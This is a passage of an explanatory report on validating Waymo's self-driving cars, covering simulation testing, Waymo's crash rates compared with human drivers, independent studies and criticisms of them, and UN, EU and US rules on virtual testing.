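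People could also check the Critic by reviewing a random sample of the runs it passed. If one in a thousand of these runs should have failed, they would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. Waymo already has different people write its safety case (the documented argument that its cars are safe enough) and run the tests, and a third reviewer looks for bias. All of them work inside the company, so an outside laboratory with its own scenes would provide a stronger check.

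Koopman's objection that simulated traffic leaves "AI talking to AI" without a ground truth applies to this whole arrangement. Waabi responds by measuring how closely simulated driving matches real driving, though its published examples are routine manoeuvres. Waymo's response relies heavily on real driving. It says that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive themselves, and that crash data collected after release confirm its earlier predictions. This is a good check for common kinds of crash. But confirming a prediction about an event that happens once in a billion miles would take years, and the software would have changed many times by then.

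### Waymo's crash record

The latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, all without a human at the wheel. Waymo gives these crash rates per million miles:

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

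The human rates come from police reports and mileage records for the same areas, adjusted to give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The rates include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its own car.

The figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although 3 is a small number, the gap is too large to be due to chance. If we treat the human rate as exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

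About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, and the reductions there are at least as large.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That rate is 68% lower.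 The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, supports the method. In a statement Waymo published in June, she said the consistency of the results across locations strengthens the conclusions. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless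 mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Other criticisms concern what the comparison leaves out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures exclude freeways, and Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Streetsblog USA also objects, in the title of its article, that the human standard is too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Instead, it uses the model of a careful driver in its simulated tests.

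A low injury total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If a fleet prevented 80 injuries to people in cars but caused 5 more among road workers, it would still look much safer overall. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* considers legal, regulatory and ethical issues alongside engineering ones in deciding whether such vehicles are safe enough. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 had no collisions there, so those errors would not affect the company's crash rates even if the comparison covered freeways.

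The crash record measures the whole system, including the sensors, the maps, the driving software, the remote staff who help the cars, and the rules about where and when they drive, so it can't show how much the simulator contributed. Waymo had also driven nearly 200 million of those miles before it announced the World Model, and was already reporting a more than tenfold reduction in serious crashes in December 2025. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets, but it provides little evidence about whether the World Model simulates rare events, such as encountering an elephant, realistically.

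### What regulators require of virtual testing

The newest rules are two texts on automated driving that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that Canada is likely to update its standards in the coming years. The other text, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, suits places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union.

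The UN rules require a safety case and a system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. Manufacturers must test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles afterwards, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Their virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the approach doesn't rely on explicit performance targets. Each manufacturer must argue that its simulator is good enough for the way it is used.

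Waymo can't compare a simulated tornado with a real test, so it could be hard to validate a simulator that generates rare events. An assessor might reasonably accept the simulator as evidence of safety for lane changes, but use it only to look for faults when simulating tornadoes. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the new UN rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

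The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, 2022/1426, requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the regulation defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and uses human driving as the baseline. As adopted, the regulation suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation.

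At 30 miles an hour, one death per 10 million hours of driving is one per 300 million miles, which is about the total distance Waymo's driverless cars have travelled. Even if its cars killed nobody, a manufacturer would need to drive them about 900 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. No company can drive that far with each new version of its software, so companies have to rely partly on simulation, or on data on less serious crashes, which happen more often.

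In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards, but it doesn't have to approve a company's simulator before the company's cars carry passengers. The UN rules would change this only if federal regulators adopted them.

California requires permission before driverless cars can operate. The DMV decides where and in what conditions they may drive, and the state's utilities commission oversees passenger service. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, and the use of its Ojai vehicle. Waymo then asked the commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

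If Waymo uses passing results from simulated tests to argue that the DMV should lift the freeway ban, it will also have to explain why its tests before the summer relaunch didn't predict the failures in autumn.
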